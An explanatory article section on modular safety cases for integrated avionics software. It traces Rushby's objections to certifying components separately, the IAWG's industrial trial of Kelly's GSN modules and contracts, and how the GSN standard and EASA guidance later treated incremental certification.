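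### Safety as a property of the whole system

A more basic objection is that engineers may not be able to divide the reasoning about safety at all. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, studied this problem for NASA at about the same time as Kelly. In *Composition of Critical Properties*, he pointed out that one component can easily make an aeroplane unsafe, though no single component can make it safe.

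Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, used Concorde's tyres to illustrate the difficulty of certifying components separately. In normal operation, the tyres carry the aircraft's weight and give off heat after the wheels retract, and engineers can specify both interactions at an interface. But a disintegrating tyre can also penetrate the fuel tanks in the wing, which the normal interface doesn't cover. The same tyre might not pose this hazard on another aircraft, so engineers have to examine the tyre and the aircraft together. Rushby concluded that modular certification in its most general form was "infeasible".

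He thought a narrower version might work. For example, engineers might first examine the software for an engine controller and for a thrust reverser, which helps slow an aircraft after landing, each in the context of the whole aircraft. They could then try to show that the two programs remain safe when they share a computer. Each program's argument would rest on assumptions about the other, and the engineers would have to show that both sets of assumptions were true.

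This can become circular in the same way as the air-data and navigation arguments. In *Modular Certification*, a talk with the same title as his report, Rushby (2002) described a rule that avoids the circularity by arguing one time step at a time. Let P be the property that the engine controller must deliver and Q the one that the thrust reverser must deliver. The engineers show that P and Q hold at the start. They then show that if Q has held up to time *t*, P holds at *t* + 1, and that if P has held up to time *t*, Q holds at *t* + 1. It follows that both always hold. Rushby used a theorem prover to check Kenneth McMillan's version of this rule.

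Certification also has to cover what happens when something fails. Rushby proposed that each component should have a series of guarantees, from level 0 for normal operation to higher levels for progressively worse failures. If a component's own faults are no worse than level *i*, and its neighbours all deliver their guarantees at level *i* or better, it must also deliver its guarantee at level *i* or better. Otherwise one failure could cause a worse one in a neighbouring component, and so on through the system. Kelly's module interface has no separate place for these fallback guarantees, although an author could write them as additional goals.

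In May 2001, four months before Rushby's report, Kelly had already answered the general objection that a modular safety case cannot deal with the behaviour of the whole system. He called this a "misconception", because the interactions can have modules of their own. His proposal was also less ambitious than the one Rushby had rejected, since his modules remain parts of a safety case for a complete system.

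The reply works only for interactions that somebody has identified. An architecture can include a module for interactions between tyres and fuel tanks, but engineers still have to look for hazards across the whole aircraft to find out that they need one.

Kelly acknowledged another limit in a footnote, where he wrote that how far engineers can reason about parts separately depends heavily on how well they can assure independence and partitioning. In his 2002 talk, Rushby identified three ways in which one program's failure can endanger another. The failing program can supply bad data, corrupt or monopolise shared resources, or lose control of the equipment it operates. Partitioning prevents only the damage to shared resources, so even perfect partitioning would not be enough. For example, an engine controller that lets thrust rise while the reverser doors are moving endangers the aircraft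 even if the engine and reverser programs have never touched each other's memory.

Ten years after Kelly's report, Rushby (2011) wrote in *Composing Safe Systems* that highly assured partitioning products were available off the shelf. He still thought it generally infeasible to guarantee a system's safety by combining guarantees about its components, because engineers also had to verify that the intended interactions between them were correct.

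### What certifiers would have to accept

The savings also depend on regulators. If they re-examine the whole safety case after every change, dividing it into modules may help the engineers but will not make approval much cheaper. Kelly found a precedent for a different process in ARINC 651, an industry guidance document on IMA from 1991. It divides certification into three tasks, each of which corresponds to part of his architecture:

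| Task in ARINC 651 | Corresponding modules |
|---|---|
| Confirm the general environment that the computer cabinet provides | Once-for-all modules, such as HardwareArg |
| Confirm the behaviour of each function in the cabinet | Application modules, such as ApplnAArg |
| Confirm the functions in combination | ApplnInteractionArg and SpecificConfigArg |

ARINC 651 also describes qualifying "building blocks", such as the data bus or the partitioning, separately and setting rules for how they work together. To certify a new or changed function, a developer would then show that the function was acceptable and that it complied with the rules. Kelly saw a close resemblance to his modules and contracts, but noted that ARINC 651 gives no details of how to represent or manage the arguments for the building blocks. It also leaves open how much credit regulators should give for following the rules,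 and encourages discussion with them. Kelly argued that regulators should require less recertification where a change leaves the contracts intact.

For regulators, this would mean relying on a module's documents without re-examining the design behind them. In *Mod Cert Research*, Rushby said those documents would have to provide "everything you need to know". But in a later talk, *Compositional Certification*, he said he knew of no stringent certification regime that endorsed building assurance from components. The US Federal Aviation Administration had some weak mechanisms for reusable software and allowed developers to certify an IMA system in stages, but it still examined the whole system the first time and reserved the right to look inside any component.

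## From 2006: the avionics industry's trial and what followed

In 2006 the Ministry of Defence paid for a trial of Kelly's method on a real aircraft's software. The Industrial Avionics Working Group (IAWG), a consortium formed in 1979, carried it out. Its members were the aerospace companies BAE Systems, General Dynamics UK, Westland Helicopters, Smiths Aerospace and Selex. Kelly worked with them, and QinetiQ, which had commissioned his 2001 report, acted as independent safety adviser.

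Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues described the trial in 2007 in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*. The Ministry was buying the aircraft, which the paper does not name, from BAE Systems. The aircraft's mission computer was an integrated modular design compatible with the ASAAC standards for military avionics. The aircraft project had a conventional safety case for the computer's software, and the IAWG wrote a full-scale modular one in parallel. The project therefore took little risk and could switch to the modular safety case later if the method matured.

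The trial covered only software, and only the construction of a modular safety case. The group saw this as a first step towards incremental certification, in which engineers re-examine only the parts of a safety case that a change affects. The group was still developing the process for incremental certification.

Before settling the module boundaries, the group listed likely changes, as Kelly had advised. New requirements could come from the Ministry, RAF crews or regulators. Hardware would become obsolete, and so would the tools for producing and maintaining the system. There were far too many changes to analyse, so the group selected some by criteria such as likelihood, size and relationship to safety. Even then, boundaries that suited one change often suited another badly, or suited the safety case but not the software design. Kelly's two-application example was too small to show this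 problem.

### Guarantees and dependencies

For each software element, the engineers recorded the properties that the element guarantees and the properties it depends on in order to do so. They called this record a dependency-guarantee relationship (DGR). Fenn and colleagues gave an example with two elements:

- Element A provides guarantee G1 if dependency D1 holds.
- Element B provides guarantee G2 if dependencies D2 and D3 both hold.

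G1 satisfies D2, so the engineers can link elements A and B and record the link in a dependency-guarantee contract. A provides G1 if D1 holds, and B provides G2 if D2 and D3 hold, so the pair guarantees G2 whenever D1 and D3 hold. A third element may guarantee D1, but its own dependencies also need support, so the links form what the group called a "daisy chain".

The chain is only as reliable as the lists of dependencies. Suppose that A also needs a working clock (D4) and that nobody wrote this down. If the clock stops, A no longer provides G1, so D2 fails, and so do G2 and everything that relies on it. The records would still show every listed dependency as satisfied. Even if the engineers responsible for B had analysed their own element perfectly, they could not see the problem from A's record.

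In the trial, engineers looked for dependencies by hand, using existing design information. They considered this adequate for the level of assurance they needed, but did not estimate how many dependencies they might have missed. They thought higher-risk systems would need a more formal method, and had begun some research on one.

DGRs also affected what the modules claimed. A module about a piece of software often made no safety claims, only claims that the software provided its guarantees. Engineers built the safety argument by joining the modules. This suits suppliers, who can argue that a component does what they promise without knowing the aircraft's hazards or even who will use the component. The main contractor then has to show that these guarantees together make the system safe.

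### Replacing away goals and contract tables

Away goals are "hard-wired" links, so whoever writes module A has to know in advance which goal in module B will provide the support. Fenn and colleagues wrote that any change to B would then force a change to A. This is too strong, because Kelly's rules let B's author rewrite the private part of the argument without changing the public goal. But A does have to change when the support moves to a different goal or module, as happens when a project replaces a component.

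Kelly's other ways of showing that a goal needed support also had faults. A diamond beneath the goal leaves the choice of module open, but it looks the same whether another module is meant to support the goal or the author hasn't finished. The diamond stays even after engineers have agreed a contract, so a reader can't find the support from the diagram. A module reference shows where the support is, but again the author has to name the module in advance.

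Kelly's contract table was meant to record these links separately. In their paper on contracts, Fenn and colleagues reported that engineers were unsure what the table should cover and struggled to fit in all the necessary information. The reasoning it left out could be complex and have its own assumptions. The table was also separate from the diagrams, so nobody could follow the whole argument in one place.

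Their replacement was a contract module, a contract written as a GSN argument. A goal that needs support points to the contract module, which points to the goal that provides it. If the source of support changes, engineers revise the contract and leave the module containing the supported goal unchanged. They still have to judge whether the new support is good enough, but they do so in the contract.

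The group's example, Contract {Z}, connects two modules. The Applications module has a goal called No_Undesired_Comms, the claim that the computer's architecture prevents undesired communication between applications. The Architecture module has a goal called Partitioning. The contract has an away goal at the top that refers to No_Undesired_Comms and another beneath it that refers to Partitioning. A strategy sits between them, and a justification explains why Partitioning supports No_Undesired_Comms.

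In contract modules, the group allowed support beneath an away goal, which is otherwise against the rules, but only beneath the goal that needs support. The module that states this goal must then leave it undeveloped, so that the goal doesn't have two competing arguments.

Contract {Z} also has to include the context of both goals. The supporting goal, Partitioning, appears to cover every partition on the computer, but a context further down in the Architecture module, Limited_Partitions, restricts the argument to partitions *p* and *q*. An engineer who looked only at the context attached to Partitioning, or to the goals above it, would miss this restriction. The contract therefore has to include restrictions from below the supporting goal as well as context inherited from above.

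If all the applications run in *p* and *q*, Partitioning may be enough. If engineers later put an application in a third partition, *r*, the contract no longer works, although the wording of both goals is unchanged.

### When two contexts are compatible

Kelly had asked engineers to check that the collective context of the modules was consistent, which the group found extremely difficult in practice. Matching contexts would be the simplest proof of consistency, but people who develop modules independently, in different technical fields, rarely write the same things down. The Architecture module might mention operating system modes that the Applications module's developers have never heard of, but that alone doesn't make Partitioning a bad source of support.

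The revised test requires that both contexts can be true at the same time and that the supporting goal is sufficient everywhere within the context of the goal it supports. The support may also cover situations outside that context.

An example in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) shows why the first condition is not enough. The standard comes from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), which now maintains the notation. In the example, one goal requires a property to hold seven days a week, but the supporting goal covers only Monday to Friday. The two contexts are compatible, since both apply on a Wednesday. Even if the weekday evidence is good, the contract is invalid because nothing supports the claim at weekends.

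Operating-system modes need the same care. If Partitioning holds only in the normal mode, engineers must check whether the computer ever leaves that mode while the applications are running, even though the Applications module contains nothing about modes. Fenn and colleagues acknowledged that judging whether contexts are compatible was a complex problem that needed more work.

In the trial, the group also added module containment to the notation, because readers found it hard to see the main structure as the number of modules grew. Every module belongs to exactly one containing module, and only modules with the same container can refer to each other. The group found this effective for keeping a large argument manageable.

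### Feasibility and cost

Fenn and colleagues concluded that the trial had shown that a modular approach to certifying this type of computer was feasible. The trial is good evidence that experienced engineers can write a modular safety case for real software when several companies take part, although the notation needed some repairs. It is much weaker evidence about certification, because the conventional safety case remained in place and they report no approval based on the modular one.

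The trial also left the question of cost open. The companies' own analysis had suggested that the cost of re-certifying a change depended mainly on the size and complexity of the whole system. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification. The group wanted the cost to depend on the size and complexity of the change instead, and drew two graphs to show the difference. Neither graph has figures, and the second shows what the group hoped to achieve. The group had two safety cases for the same software, so it could have put one change through both and compared the work, but it reported no such comparison.

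They did say when they expected the method to pay, using five criteria:

1. **Expected changes.** The likely changes should affect less of a modular safety case than of a conventional one. If nobody expects the system to change, most of the benefit disappears.
2. **Reuse.** A project gains more if it can use the same components and their arguments again, though it costs more to write a module general enough for that.
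3. **Modularity of the design.** Engineers must be able to argue about each element separately, about the interactions between elements, and about the absence of interference, all to the required level of assurance.
4. **Bought-in components and suppliers' co-operation.** A supplier must provide either a safety case module or enough evidence for the buyer to write one.
5. **Size and complexity.** A change to a small system may cost too little for the savings to matter.

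The group tried an assessment based on these criteria in a helicopter case study. They also noted that a project needs a supportive customer, adequate software tools and trained people.

The criteria amount to comparing an initial cost with later savings. If a modular safety case costs an extra *E* to build and saves *s* on each change, it pays for itself after *E/s* changes. Fenn and colleagues didn't give a figure for either. In about 2013 the University of York described modular GSN as the technical basis of eight years of IAWG work for the Ministry and mentioned a BAE Systems Chairman's Award in 2007, but it gave no figure for the savings.

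### The 2012 process and a truck's fuel gauge

By 2012, after further trials, the IAWG had written up its method as the Modular Software Safety Case process, which has eight steps. In the first four, engineers analyse the likely changes, plan the software design and the safety case architecture together, construct the modules and integrate them. The other four steps add the incremental stage that was missing in 2007. When there is a change, engineers assess its impact, reconstruct the affected modules, reintegrate them and appraise the result.

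Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, applied the main steps of the process to a system that estimates how much fuel is left in a Scania truck. If the gauge is wrong, the truck may stop unexpectedly, and its power steering and brakes may fail. Jaradat and colleagues found that the process gave little guidance on assessing the impact of a change, because its worked example showed only the results of that step.

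They therefore added version numbers to the evidence. Each item lists the versions of the software and other inputs used to produce it. If a test used version 3.2 of the code and the current version is 3.3, the result is suspect until somebody checks it or repeats the test. A program could find such mismatches, but Jaradat and colleagues still did this by hand. A person also has to decide whether a suspect claim is still true.

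They tried this on a hypothetical change, adding a display of how far the truck can travel before it runs out of fuel. To make room for the extra calculation, engineers would merge the low-fuel warning into the part of the program that estimates the fuel level. Of the example's five safety case modules, the list of affected elements includes all of the low-fuel warning module and parts of the modules on safety requirements and integration testing. It omits the fuel estimation module, which would presumably have to take over the argument about the warning. If so, the change affects four of the five modules.

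That is poor containment for a change Jaradat and colleagues had identified in the first step. A single module for the estimate and the warning would have contained it better, and engineers following the process are supposed to choose module boundaries with such changes in mind. But they had simplified the architecture to illustrate impact analysis, so their example is weak evidence of how well the full process would limit a change. It also doesn't test contract modules, because they joined the modules with away goals.

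### What the GSN standard adopted

Users of GSN from industry and universities began work on a common standard in 2007. All four people who wrote the IAWG's paper on contracts contributed to Origin Consulting (York)'s *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011). Version 3 followed in 2021, and Bueno Momčilović's *OntoGSN* (2025), a machine-readable model of the notation, was still based on it in January 2026.

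Version 3 includes contract modules and module containment but keeps the older methods. Authors may still link modules directly with away goals, ideally with a contract table to check that they have covered everything. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends a contract written in GSN where a match needs its own argument, for example because the two goals do not correspond exactly. A new symbol beneath a goal shows that a contract will support it, which resolves the ambiguity of the diamond.

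The standard also adds a fourth step to Kelly's three for combining modules. Engineers must confirm that the supporting goals are relevant and sufficient, and a public goal that a contract relies on must have adequate support in its own module. This closes the gap in Kelly's third step, where engineers checked only that a goal existed.

Kelly wanted every module to expose all its evidence, but Version 3 of the standard lets an author choose which evidence to make public and publish different interfaces for different partners. The working group's slides, *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), give protecting intellectual property as one reason to do this. Suppliers may be more willing to co-operate on those terms, but the interfaces will not show a conflict between two pieces of private evidence.

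Ordinary document control can also undo the benefit of modules. If every module's report cites the exact issue number of the others, a new issue of one report makes all the others out of date. The working group suggests a single index that lists the current version of every module, so engineers need to reissue only the changed module and the index.

The same group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) refers readers to the IAWG process and describes some properties that remain hard to divide, with timing as the main example. Suppose four components, each with a budget of 10 milliseconds, run one after another and must all finish within 35. The budgets add up to 40, so the modular argument fails. A test of the whole system might show that it never takes more than 30, because the components never all reach their worst times together, but engineers may have to repeat that test whenever one component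 changes.

The guidance also warns that interfaces take effort to define, especially where high assurance is needed, and that they bring little benefit between low-assurance parts that are unlikely to change. In 2021 very few software tools fully supported modular arguments. gsn2x, a tool based on Version 3, supports them only partially. According to its undated page *Standard support*, it handles neither module interfaces nor contracts between modules.

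### Approval in stages for civil aircraft

Civil aviation has its own guidance on approving shared computers in stages. The American document is DO-297, and its European equivalent, ED-124, appeared in July 2007. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts ED-124, with changes, as one way to show that such a computer meets its requirements. EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) sets out those changes.

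EASA uses "incremental certification" in a different sense from the IAWG. In EASA's sense, the agency grants "compliance credit" to a platform or an application considered independently, based on work done at an intermediate stage. The credit is evidence that a component has met certain objectives, and it may be partial, leaving the other objectives for a later stage. The IAWG was mainly concerned with changes to systems that already have approval.

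The two approaches have something in common. The supplier of a shared computing module must define its "usage domain", an exhaustive list of the conditions under which the module keeps its stated properties. These conditions work much like the dependencies in a DGR, and omitting one would be as dangerous as omitting a dependency. Application developers show that their software respects the conditions, and whoever integrates the system checks the whole set of applications against them. One purpose is to guarantee the performance of the complete system without re-verifying every application on it.

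EASA does not go as far as ED-124 in approving components separately. It rejected ED-124's letters of acceptance, along with the similar American letters for reusable software, as unworkable under its rules. EASA can certify an aircraft type or a change to one, or it can authorise an item of equipment under a European technical standard order. One such order covers IMA platforms and modules, so a supplier can get a shared computer approved before anyone installs it, but software cannot get its own acceptance letter from EASA, however good the argument for it.
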